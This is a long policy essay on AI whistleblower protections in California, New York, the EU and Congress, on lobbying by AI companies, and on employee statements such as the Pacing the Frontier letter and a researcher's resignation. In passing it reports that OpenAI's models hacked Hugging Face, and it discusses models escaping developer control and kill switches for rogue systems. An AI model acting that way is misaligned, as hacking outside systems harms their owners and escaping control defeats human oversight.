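Experience in finance shows how much these definitions matter. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects people who report fraud at public companies, but officials at first read it narrowly. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) report in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the Department of Labor dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many of them because the employee worked for a private subsidiary. Congress amended the law in 2010. Gitau and colleagues, who work with AIWI and want the federal bill to pass, expect the same problem for outside evaluators.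 An evaluator works for a testing organisation, not the developer, so the bill might not protect one who reports that the developer misrepresented the results.

### Reporting a false safety statement

In the consultation example, the engineer's second test found a serious weakness in a model's safeguards against biological weapons. Suppose the company then announces that no test has ever found one.

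SB 53 prohibits large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks or how they manage them, so the announcement may be illegal. That gives the engineer much better protection, because section 1102.5 covers reports of any legal violation. Any of the company's employees in California could report the announcement to the Attorney General, even if they are not "covered employees" under SB 53. The Institute for Law & AI says employees were never previously protected for correcting a company's statements about its safety framework.

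SB 53 exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so the company might argue that the engineer's test was informal and that nobody took it seriously. But the engineer needs only to have had reasonable cause to think the statement was illegal, and could therefore keep the protection even if the company wins that argument.

Trade secrets are a bigger difficulty, because Section 1102.5 does not stop employers from acting against employees who reveal them, and a log showing exactly how to defeat the safeguards may well qualify as one. SB 53's whistleblower section has no such exclusion. A 2016 federal law also shields people from trade secret liability if they disclose a secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of the law. Even so, the engineer would be wise to start by telling the Attorney General that a test contradicts the announcement,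 and to get legal advice before handing over the log.

Neither California statute would protect the engineer if they gave the story to a newspaper. The EU directive would in some cases, for example if the engineer had reported to an authority that took no appropriate action within three months (sometimes six), or if the public faced imminent danger.

### Reporting a danger that breaks no law

Bullock and Arnold describe a harder case, in which a hypothetical company releases a model that can plan cyberattacks, with safeguards that its staff think are easy to evade. They put the possible damage at tens of millions of dollars. Section 1102.5 protects an employee who reports this only if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the company is breaking a law.

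SB 53 sets a high threshold for harm, though it does not require a breach of the law. The definitions that FindLaw reproduces limit "catastrophic risk" to a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model that helps with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. Bullock and Arnold's example does not meet this definition because the damage is too small. The Institute for Law & AI also reads the definition as excluding any cyberattack that a human directs, however large. The company's misleading account of its tests may also fall outside SB 53, because the ban on false statements concerns catastrophic risks.

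By contrast, the engineer who saw a 1 in 500 chance of an epidemic killing 100,000 people has a good claim to protection under SB 53, because that engineer belongs to the test team and fears a biological weapon. The statute requires a "material" risk but sets no minimum probability, so 1 in 500 might be enough, while the colleagues' estimate of 1 in 100,000 might be too low. The colleagues' disagreement would be evidence against the engineer but would not settle the matter, because reasonable people can reach different conclusions from the same tests.

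SB 53 also leaves some employees who report internally unprotected from retaliation. Covered employees may use the company's anonymous channel if they believe in good faith that there is a danger, but the ban on retaliation applies only if they have reasonable cause. An engineer with a sincere but poorly supported worry could use the channel as intended, be identified by the company, and have no claim under SB 53 if the company retaliated.

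New York and Illinois have broader general laws. New York's protects employees and contractors who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if it threatens only one person. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, quote a similar Illinois provision that requires a good-faith belief. Both laws would probably cover the cyberattack example. The two states' frontier laws, the RAISE Act and SB 315, widen this protection indirectly by creating new duties for developers. An employee who reports a breach of one of these duties is reporting a violation of law.

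The EU's AI Act instead requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm across the EU market. Releasing a model behind safeguards that the company's own experts consider worthless may well breach that duty. Because a general duty like this makes more dangers unlawful, employees can safely report more of them.

The federal bill would help with the cyberattack example, since it has no minimum number of deaths. But it protects reports of a "failure to appropriately respond" to a danger, and this company did respond, with weak safeguards. Gitau and colleagues call this a built-in defence for employers and would delete the phrase. Their objection is persuasive, because the employee would have to show that the company's response was inadequate, which is usually the question in dispute. The protection only stops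 the company from punishing the person who reported the danger, and does not penalise the company for the danger itself. This answers a possible defence of the wording, that a company that has dealt properly with a danger should not have to answer to the government for it.

### Telling a legislator that the employer is wrong

These laws give little protection to the engineer who tells the aide that the last round of tests took three weeks. If the company sincerely believes its estimate of "months", the engineer has no violation or danger to report.

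Section 1102.5 covers testimony to public bodies, but only if the employee reasonably believes it reveals a breach of the law. The federal bill would protect disclosures to any member of Congress, but only about violations, dangers or security lapses, and this aide works for a state legislator. SB 53 doesn't list legislators, and the Institute for Law & AI doubts that even members of Congress count as a "federal authority". New York's general law protects disclosures to legislators and their staff, but only about a violation or a danger. These laws therefore give an engineer more protection for accusing the company of a crime than for correcting a number.

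If, however, the company knows that its estimate is false, the engineer could argue that it has made a misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk, which SB 53 forbids. Reporting that to the Attorney General would be safer than telling the aide, because a phone call with a legislator's office may not count as a report to a government agency or as testimony in an inquiry.

The constitutional right to free speech restrains the government, not private employers, so it does not cover what whistleblower law leaves out. In California, however, *Labor Code section 1101* (Public.Law) bars company policies that control or direct employees' political activities. Section 1102, in Justia's *2009 California Labor Code* (2009), bars employers from using the threat of dismissal to make employees follow or avoid a course of political action. In 1979 the California Supreme Court read "political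 activity" to include supporting a cause as well as a candidate.

An engineer who tells the aide on a free evening, "Your boss should pass this bill", therefore has a good claim to protection. "The tests took three weeks" is harder to classify because it is a fact about the engineer's work, and the company could say that it dismissed the engineer for revealing confidential information, not for political activity. Legal Aid at Work's *Your Right as an Employee to Engage in Political Activity* warns that this area of law is still evolving. The penalties are also small. A corporation can be fined at most $5,000, according to Legal Aid at Work's *Your Workplace Rights as a Political Protester*, although an employee can also recover lost pay. California law protects the engineer's opinion of the bill better than the engineer's technical advice, even though the advice is far more useful to the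 aide.

A federal labour law, the National Labor Relations Act of 1935, also protects employees who act together to improve their working conditions, whether or not they belong to a union. In 1978 the US Supreme Court held that this protection can cover appeals to legislators. If ten safety engineers asked a legislator for a law letting staff refuse to sign incomplete test reports, they could argue that the request concerned their own working conditions. The engineer on the phone is acting alone and talking about test times, so the Act probably doesn't apply. It also excludes independent contractors and supervisors, including many senior researchers who run teams. Employees can lose its protection if they attack the company's product without connecting the attack to a labour dispute.

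Legislators could close much of this gap by protecting truthful answers to questions from a legislature or its staff, while letting employers require that secrets be shared only through a confidential procedure. The main objection is that companies would lose control over who speaks for them. Requiring engineers to say they are speaking for themselves would address most of that concern.

### Proving retaliation

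Employers rarely admit that they dismissed someone for speaking up, so a case often depends on who has to prove what. Under SB 53, the employee must first show that the protected report was a "contributing factor" in the dismissal, though not necessarily the main reason. The standard of proof is a preponderance of the evidence, meaning more likely than not.

If the employee succeeds, the employer must prove by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard, that it would have done the same for legitimate, independent reasons even if the employee had never reported anything. A jury that thinks the company's explanation is probably true, but is not firmly convinced, should find for the employee. California applies the same rule to claims under section 1102.5. Work Lawyers' *Labor Code § 1102.5, California’s Whistleblower Retaliation Law* calls the section one of the most powerful tools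 against retaliation, partly because of a 2022 decision by the state's Supreme Court. The federal bill takes a similar test from aviation law. The EU directive goes further. Once employees show that they made a protected report and then suffered harm, the court presumes retaliation unless the employer proves otherwise.

OpenAI's dismissal of Ryan Beiermeister in January 2026 may be an example of this. Tech Policy Press reports that it came within weeks of her objections. OpenAI says it dismissed her for discriminating against a male employee, which she denies.

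If the case went to court, Beiermeister would first have to show that the law protected her objections. An erotica feature in ChatGPT is not a catastrophic risk, so SB 53's protection for reports of danger would not apply. Section 1102.5 would cover an internal complaint if she had reasonable cause to believe the feature would break a law, such as one protecting children. If she had only called the feature unwise, her claim would probably fail, even if OpenAI fired her for saying so.

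If the law did protect her objections, the short interval before the dismissal would help her show that they contributed to it. OpenAI would then need strong evidence that it would have dismissed her over the discrimination complaint alone. That evidence would be stronger if the complaint predated her objections, if the investigators did not know about them, and if the company had dismissed other managers for similar conduct. It would be weaker if the complaint surfaced only after she objected, or if others had kept their jobs after doing worse. The public accounts don't settle these points. OpenAI may be entirely right, in which case the law would let the dismissal stand, because raising a concern does not excuse misconduct.

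Performance reviews can matter too. In July 2026 Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to Meta about an allegation that it had dismissed two anonymous whistleblowers after they cooperated with a Senate committee investigating child safety. His office's *Grassley Probes Meta on Disclosures Alleging Company Disregarded Child Safety Risks* (2026) quotes the allegation that both had "consistently received exemplary performance evaluations". Grassley asked Meta to reply if it disagreed. Good reviews make a sudden dismissal for poor work hard to explain, but they reveal little about whether a dismissal for misconduct was justified.

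Gitau and colleagues would add to the federal bill a presumption of retaliation whenever an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a protected report. The employer could rebut it. An employee who expects to be dismissed could exploit the rule by filing a hasty complaint, but the employer would usually have records showing that its reasons for the dismissal predated the complaint. An employer could also avoid the presumption by waiting until the 90 days had passed before retaliating.

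### What a successful claim is worth

The federal bill would provide double back pay, but this may not cover a dismissed engineer's losses, because AI companies pay much of their staff's income in equity. The engineer in the earlier example loses $3 million of unvested equity when dismissed after one year. If the salary was $400,000 and the case takes 18 months, lost pay comes to $600,000, which the bill would double to $1.2 million, well short of the lost equity. Gitau and colleagues say that courts have not settled whether such claims include unvested equity, and they want the bill to mention it explicitly. Reinstatement might restart the vesting, though most people would not want to return to a company they had just sued.

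Section 1102.5's penalty of $10,000 would do little to deter a large frontier developer. SB 53 defines "large" as having annual revenue above $500 million, and a company at that threshold takes in $10,000 about every ten minutes. Gitau and colleagues propose a federal fine of up to 1% of worldwide revenue, which would be up to $5 million for a company at the threshold. Damages and bad publicity probably deter companies more than the existing penalty does.

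SB 53 lets a covered employee ask a court for a temporary order while the case continues, which is more useful than damages to an employee who cannot wait. The judge must consider whether the company's conduct would frighten other staff into silence, and the company cannot suspend the order by appealing. The federal bill has no equivalent. Under that bill, the employee must first go to the Department of Labor and can go to federal court only if the department has not made a final decision within 180 days. The bill also does not expressly stop an employer from threatening an employee's visa, which may be the most effective threat against an engineer from abroad.

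### Would the FRONTIER Act displace state protections?

Congress could also weaken the state laws. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act, whose contents list includes a section on retaliation against AI whistleblowers (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *The Great American AI Act*, 2026). They then split the draft into separate bills. The one on catastrophic risk, the FRONTIER Act, has no whistleblower section. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that Obernolte introduced it on 23 July, hoped for a committee hearing in November, and thought the bills could be combined into one for a vote in December.

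Section 9 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still enforce general laws that do not target AI developers, so Section 1102.5 and the general laws of New York and Illinois would remain in force.

SB 53's whistleblower section targets AI developers, so the exception for general laws would not cover it. But the FRONTIER Act describes transparency and incident reporting as disclosures by a developer, and an employee's report to the Attorney General is not one. The better reading is that SB 53's ban on retaliation would remain in force. A company would have some basis for arguing otherwise, because the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and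 SB 315 as laws the provision targets.

Even if the ban survived, it would protect less. Employees can report a false safety statement today because SB 53 makes the statement illegal. If states could no longer enforce that rule, there might be no breach of state law to report. Section 1102.5 also covers breaches of federal law, so federal duties would partly replace the state rule, but protection would depend on how closely they matched it. The National Whistleblower Center (2025) objected more broadly to earlier preemption plans, warning that eliminating state AI laws would remove critical protections. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but judged it harmful overall as written because of its sweeping preemption. Congress could avoid most of the problem by passing the AI Whistleblower Protection Act together with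 the FRONTIER Act and stating that state whistleblower laws remain in force.

### How broad protection should be

Supporters of broader protection argue that a high threshold keeps some people from reporting dangers that would have met it, because nobody can reliably classify a new danger in advance. An engineer who notices a model behaving oddly may not know whether it could kill more or fewer than 50 people. Tech Policy Press adds that federal law has for decades protected government employees who report "substantial and specific" dangers, and that courts have not required a catastrophe.

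Employers worry that broad protection would expose secrets and encourage weak claims. The law firm Debevoise tells companies in *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026) that whistleblowers may have valid concerns but lack the context for a decision. It also notes that the SEC's whistleblower office has complained of frivolous claims for awards. That evidence applies only loosely here, because the SEC pays whistleblowers and the laws in the table do not. An engineer who expects legal protection but no payment has less reason to invent a danger.

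The worry about secrets depends more on who receives a report than on what it may be about. Bullock and Arnold think the federal bill is a sensible balance because it covers dangers that break no law but protects only reports to officials or within the company. They acknowledge that it would probably not cover highly speculative fears or disclosures to the media and watchdog groups. Gitau and colleagues would protect people who go public when other channels have failed or a serious danger is imminent. That is reasonable for an emergency if the law requires stronger evidence than it does for a confidential report.

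The wording of a whistleblower law can also change how companies behave. A draft of the California report by Bommasani and colleagues suggested protecting employees who reported risky conduct that violated company policy, even if it broke no law. In comments written in a personal capacity and published by the Institute for Law & AI, Bullock and Arnold objected that this would discourage companies from adopting strong policies. Suppose one company promises an outside test before every release and its competitor promises nothing. If both release a model without that test, only the first company's staff would be protected for reporting it. Bullock and Arnold recommended basing protection on how serious and likely the danger is.

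SB 53 mostly follows that advice. Large developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it, so an employee who reports a breach of the framework is reporting a breach of the law. But a company can still write a vague framework that is hard to break. Vagueness helps the company less because the law also protects reports of danger, though this protection applies only to covered employees and catastrophic risks.

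Protection is also of limited use if nobody acts on the report. The Institute for Law & AI notes that California's Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks. SB 53 also doesn't require the Attorney General to keep a whistleblower's identity confidential. Bullock and Arnold proposed a secure government office to receive reports about AI, with procedures for handling secrets and passing warnings to people who can act. Such an office would address much of the companies' concern about leaks and give engineers a better reason to risk reporting.

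## Company positions and staff views in lawmaking

An engineer who corrects an employer's figures in front of a legislator has little legal protection, so it matters how the employer arrives at them. A claim like the "months" in the aide's case can reach a legislature without anyone lying.

Suppose the policy team asks the engineer how long the tests take. The engineer replies that the last round took three weeks, that testing a more capable model might take six, and that two extra testers would shorten both. The policy team writes "several weeks, and possibly longer for future models". A lawyer who doesn't want to commit the company to a number changes this to "may take months". A trade association that also represents less experienced companies then tells legislators that the bill "would delay research by months". Each person could defend their own change, but the three-week figure and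 the advice about extra testers are gone. The company could catch this by sending the final text back to the engineer, who would need about ten minutes to read it.

### How companies deliver a position

AI companies often publish a policy proposal and then promote it in private. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* notes that OpenAI released a blueprint for a federal law on 2 June 2026, the same week Sam Altman met congressional leaders. Anthropic published its own framework that month and later gave a few congressional offices a version written as a bill. Former officials do some of this work. Albergotti (2025) reported in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump’s big bill* that Anthropic had hired Elizabeth Kelly and Tarun Chhabra from the Biden administration, along with policy staff who had worked for Republicans. Such staff know how Congress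 works but depend on colleagues in research for facts about the models.

Companies can also put evidence into written responses to government consultations, but they cite less of it than most other organisations do. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) counted the sources in 2,664 substantial comments on 40 US consultations and proposed rules about AI. A business comment of typical length cited about four sources, while a comment of the same length from a university or a civil society group cited more than nine. Trade associations cited legal sources at over three times the rate of individual businesses. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies and their associations divide the work, with companies writing informally and associations supplying the legal and governmental evidence.

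These results count against the theory that companies use public comments to bury regulators in technical information. They may instead suggest that companies provide too little. A count of citations would miss unpublished test results, which are often a company's most useful evidence, but regulators cannot check those results from a description alone. The study also covers businesses of every kind, so it offers little evidence about frontier developers in particular.

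Companies and their leaders also spend money on elections. Leading the Future, a political fund that prefers light national rules to state laws, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI regulation. Brockman gave his own money, but a legislator who fears a hostile campaign may not care whether the money came from him or from OpenAI. Political spending can affect which bills have a chance of passing, and therefore which questions legislators ask engineers.

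### When influence becomes capture

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, define regulatory capture as a policy outcome that harms the public interest and results from industry influence. Both conditions are necessary, so a harmful law that companies did not influence is not capture. An engineer who gives accurate advice also does not contribute to capture if the resulting law serves the public, even if the advice suits the employer.

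The study is based on 17 interviews from January and February 2024. The interviewees included a current and a former congressional staffer, but most worked at universities, research organisations, think tanks or advocacy groups, four of them in Europe or Britain. The interviewer showed them a list of ways in which companies might influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI.

| Method of influence | Interviews that raised it | Example from the interviews |
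|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Arguing that regulation would make the US lose a race with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners with policymakers |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding university labs and so shaping what they study |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding facts about training data |
| Status | 7 | Claiming that only the people who build AI understand it |
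| Media capture | 7 | Paying for sponsored articles |

Most interviewees feared that companies would obtain weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, which is what people in AI debates usually mean by capture. Most interviewees did not think that companies had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI.

Of these methods, information management involves engineers most directly. Interviewees described companies that withheld important details or publicised only flattering examples. But engineers can also serve a company's purposes by being forthcoming. The former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies prefer to argue about technical details, where legislators are bound to lose. An engineer could answer every question about test times truthfully and still help the company steer a hearing away from whether the model should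 be released at all.

The study has a large gap because the researchers contacted nobody working for a developer of general-purpose AI. No interviewee could describe from a current job how such a company decides its position, or defend that position. The sample was not random, and showing people a list of methods may have prompted some of their answers. The counts record how often a method came up, not how well it worked, so the study is more useful as a catalogue of methods than as a measure of anyone's influence.

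### SB 1047

In 2024, some AI companies and their own staff publicly disagreed over a California bill, SB 1047. Senator Scott Wiener wrote the bill, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to adopt a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors.

OpenAI opposed the bill. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener in August that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that Congress should make such rules instead. Google and Meta also objected. Anthropic asked for amendments in July and got many of them. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain.

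On 9 September more than 100 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI asked Newsom to sign the bill. They wrote as individuals, not on behalf of their employers. Most of their letter was advocacy, but they also made one important technical point, that it was feasible for companies to test whether their strongest models could cause severe harm. Few people were better placed to judge that. However, they did not say how long the tests would take or how much they would cost, so Newsom could not use the letter to check what the companies had told him.

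Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. He objected that it selected models by size and cost, and might miss smaller ones that were just as dangerous. He could have accepted everything the employees said about testing and still objected, because knowing that a test is feasible doesn't settle which models the law should cover.

Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower bill by the same senator that relies mainly on disclosure. Anthropic supported it before it passed. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*, the company had considered the lessons of SB 1047 and thought powerful AI would advance before Washington reached agreement. The employees' letter may have helped keep the subject under discussion, but Newsom had commissioned expert advice in the meantime, so nobody can say how much the letter contributed.

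SB 53 led to a different kind of dissent. OpenAI had subpoenaed documents from several nonprofits in its court case with Elon Musk. In October 2025 Nathan Calvin of Encode, a small nonprofit that had campaigned for SB 53, wrote that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home with a demand for his private messages, including those with legislators. Kwon replied that Encode had taken Musk's side in the case and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding Encode.

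Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, publicly criticised the company, calling this "possibly a risk to my whole career", and warned that OpenAI must not become a frightening power. The post revealed no secrets, because the subpoena was already public. Achiam could object without knowing why the company had sent it, because even a subpoena with a sound legal purpose may discourage a small organisation from talking to legislators. A senior employee can reasonably tell the company that this harm is too great.

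### The Pacing the Frontier statement

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a much larger group of employees warned the US government in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that companies might be close to automating AI research. Progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results, they warned. They wrote that competition makes it hard for any company or country to slow down alone, and that nobody yet has the means to slow everyone at once. So they asked the government to support international work on technical and political means to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development.

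The AI staff asked the US for a way to pace AI, not for an immediate slowdown. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) made this clear on the first day, but CNN's report, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold), began by saying that the staff had urged the government to slow AI development. A legislator who relied on CNN's opening line would have misunderstood the request.

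The list had 1,134 names when Stan reported on it and 1,224 a day later, and it eventually reached nearly 1,400. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the blogger thezvi quotes Andrew Trask, who compared the signatures with the number of employees on LinkedIn. About 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed by then, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. These figures probably understate support among engineers, because LinkedIn also counts salespeople and lawyers. They don't show that the other employees disagreed, since some may never have seen the statement and others may have feared for their jobs.

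A list like this is only as reliable as the organisers' checks on who signed. One OpenAI employee appears under the pseudonym "roon". Roon explained that the signature had carried a real name until the organisers decided that the pseudonym was "cooler", so in this case they knew who had signed. A legislator who wants to rely on such a list should ask whether the organisers confirmed every name, for example by writing to a work email address.

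A notice on the statement's website says that the 76 personal comments do not necessarily represent any company's views. But the site also lists signatories' employers and job titles, which are why people pay attention to the comments. The signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement, and OpenAI added that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future". Meta declined to comment.

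### What a letter shows when the boss has signed it

Staff at OpenAI, Google and Meta who supported SB 1047 contradicted their employers, whereas the Anthropic and OpenAI staff who signed the 2026 statement agreed with theirs. A sceptic could therefore call the later statement corporate lobbying through more sympathetic spokespeople.

Critics of regulatory capture have long worried about this kind of help. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that policymakers who know they lack expertise turn to dominant technology companies, which are "not disinterested". The companies had something to gain here. A request for tools that governments might use later restricts them less than a rule that applies now. A pacing agreement among today's leaders might also make it harder for newcomers to catch up. According to The Irish Times, the companies also feared trouble with antitrust law if they agreed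 among themselves to slow down, a problem that government support could solve.

One reply is that technology companies don't usually behave this way. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that they have rarely lobbied for rules to keep out competitors in recent decades, although it concedes that large ones have often exploited existing rules. This is only weak evidence about an industry that has changed so much in a few years. A better reply is that a company with a stake in a policy can still be right about it. If competition really does prevent any company from slowing down alone, then both a selfish company and a public-spirited one would request a government effort. The antitrust problem is also real, regardless of who benefits from solving it.

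When a chief executive signs a letter, each employee's signature becomes less informative. Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 50% chance that a given engineer is seriously worried about automated research. If the company opposes the letter, a worried engineer might be 20 times as likely to sign it as an unworried one, because few people would annoy their employer over something they don't believe. A signature then raises the probability that the engineer is worried to 95% (20/21). If the chief executive has already signed, some unworried engineers will sign to fit in, and a worried one might be only four times as likely to sign. A signature then raises the probability to 80% (4/5). These ratios are invented, but the direction is right, and an employee's signature is still substantial evidence of worry even after the chief executive has signed.

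Senior support also makes it safer for worried staff to sign, so more of them will. The statement is good evidence that many insiders expect trouble. It also undercuts the claim, which one interviewee attributed to AI executives who oppose regulation, that the people who build AI are not worried because they understand it. The statement is much weaker evidence that an international pacing effort would work, because AI engineers are not experts in diplomacy or treaty verification. A legislator could learn more by asking ten signatories what they had seen at work that made them sign.

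### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a British researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and explained why in posts on X. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He also wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, according to NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026). He told NPR that he had seen how fast the systems were improving while nobody yet knew how to control them safely.

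Colleagues had already heard most of what was in the posts. One Anthropic employee wrote in an internal chat that Coxon had taken "the group chat public", The Irish Times reported. Other researchers then spoke up under their own names without resigning. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote that he was worried about the same outcome. These statements support Coxon's account of what some colleagues believe, but they don't show that most colleagues believe it, since alarmed people have more reason to post.

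On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling on companies and governments to slow the pace of AI development. He also promised to bring outside evaluators into Anthropic, and Altman said that OpenAI would do the same. Representative Ro Khanna called the outpouring "a wake-up call" and proposed a federal AI agency. Senator Josh Hawley announced an investigation into OpenAI. The Hugging Face attack had already alarmed many people, and more than 15 states were investigating it, so Coxon's resignation probably affected the timing of these steps more than their substance.

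Coxon testified to the New York City Council on 5 October at the request of its speaker, Julie Menin. He told the council, "We do not know how to control any AI system yet," according to The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*. The council was considering a "kill switch" to shut down rogue systems. Coxon said such tools might help in the short term but would probably not be enough, and that the most advanced AI development needed to slow down. The Jamaica Observer's *‘Reckless’ AI firms can’t control models, says whistleblower* (2026) also quotes him calling AI companies "extremely reckless given the stakes".

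Most of Coxon's testimony was expert opinion and advocacy, though news reports called him a whistleblower. His answer about the kill switch was the most useful part for the council because he addressed a specific proposal and admitted that it had some value. The claim of recklessness is harder for a council member to use without details of which precautions a company had skipped, and a former employee may be unable to give those details without breaking a confidentiality agreement.

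The companies described their precautions in equally general terms. CBS News' *New York City Council AI hearing on Monday to feature testimony* reports that an OpenAI executive had written to the council that the company tests for dangerous capabilities, monitors for failures and sometimes pauses training. Such statements are compatible with Coxon's, because a company can take all these precautions and still do too little. The hearing was also a poor place to resolve the difference. BetaNYC's *NYC Council hearing transcripts* lists 106 speakers in just over ten hours, an average of less than six minutes each.

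Menin wanted more insiders to come forward. *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026) quotes an invitation to current and former employees to give information on the record or in confidence. One of Menin's bills would pay whistleblowers a share of the fines that the city recovers from AI companies. The payments might draw out evidence of violations, but they would not reward an engineer who wants to correct a number, because honest mistakes don't lead to fines.

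### Anthropic's draft bill

Eleven days after the hearing, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. The draft would require developers to test their models, publish safety plans and protect whistleblowers. It would also allow the government to block a dangerous model, but only under strict conditions, which CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* sets out:

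- The model must pose a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on the scale that SB 53 calls catastrophic, with over 50 people dead or badly hurt, or damage above $1 billion.
- The risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.
- The Commerce Department must persuade a federal judge in Washington to order the suspension, and no other federal body may suspend a model.

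Independent evaluators would register with the department and have 72 hours to report any imminent risk of this kind. AI companies could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. The draft would also override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*.

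Critics contrasted the draft with Anthropic's reputation. In 2025 Amodei had publicly opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, calling it "far too blunt an instrument", according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) said that states should keep full authority to legislate "absent a strong federal law". Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. Hashim believed that Anthropic's business interests had outweighed its concern for safety.

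Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied two days after the leak. In a statement quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, he said that policymakers had wanted to see the framework written as a bill, and that the draft did not include everything Anthropic hoped to see in law. The draft would leave child protection and whistleblower laws to the states. He said Anthropic still believed that only a very strong federal standard should override state law, and would revise the wording to match. iXBT's *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026) adds that the company promised to reconsider the risk thresholds and to stop developers from seeking out the most lenient evaluator. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, attacked the draft from the other side, warning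 that its definition of a frontier model could cover much of Silicon Valley and hurt startups.

Anthropic's positions are consistent on paper, because it had always allowed for a strong federal law that overrode some state rules. The dispute is over whether this law would be strong. thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* reproduces one of the more balanced answers, from Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI. Bullock called the draft "pretty reasonable" and better than the FRONTIER Act on auditors' access to information, but weaker on emergency shutdowns and on the government's power to write detailed rules. He added that someone who took safety seriously might still want to limit those powers, for fear that a president would use them against a company he disliked.

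Anthropic had a particular reason for that fear, since the government had forced it to suspend its most advanced models in June. A rule that makes suspension difficult would protect the company from a repeat, and it might also protect the public from an arbitrary government. Legislators can't tell from the text which motive led to the rule, but they don't need to know if they can find out whether the thresholds would work.

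In the earlier epidemic example, one engineer put the chance that a model would help to kill 100,000 people at 1 in 500. That death toll is far above the draft's threshold. But laboratory tests mostly show what a model can do, and they can't show whether anyone is planning an attack. If judges took "imminent" to mean that an attack was close, the government might never be able to block such a model before its release. If they took it to mean that the release was close, the rule could work. A member of a testing team would probably notice this problem sooner than a lobbyist.

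The published criticism of the draft came mostly from outside Anthropic. In his first post, thezvi said he was writing quickly partly so employees could investigate and ask questions. Anthropic's staff were in an unusually good position to do so, since almost a tenth of them had signed a statement calling for stronger oversight. But signing it didn't commit anyone to a view on this bill. A signatory could want tools for slowing AI development and still prefer that judges decide when the government may stop a model.

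### What a dissenting employee owes a legislator

Suppose a congressional aide asks an Anthropic engineer for an opinion of the draft, and the engineer thinks the word "imminent" in it would make the blocking power useless. The engineer may decline to answer, because loyalty can justify keeping one's political opinions private and the aide can find plenty of other critics.

An engineer who does answer should be more careful than a lobbyist, because officials expect lobbyists to be biased. Officials tend to believe an employee who contradicts the company, because the employee seems to have nothing to gain and a job to lose. A dissenter can abuse this trust by presenting one side as a full account of what happens inside the company.

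The engineer should include facts that help the company. These might include the draft's good provisions on auditors' access and any past tests that raised false alarms about harmless models. Those false alarms are the best argument for a high threshold, and the aide is unlikely to hear about them from outside critics. The engineer should also explain the company's reasons fairly, including its experience in June. Likewise, an engineer who thinks the draft is too strict should include facts that favor strict rules and explain the reasons for them fairly.

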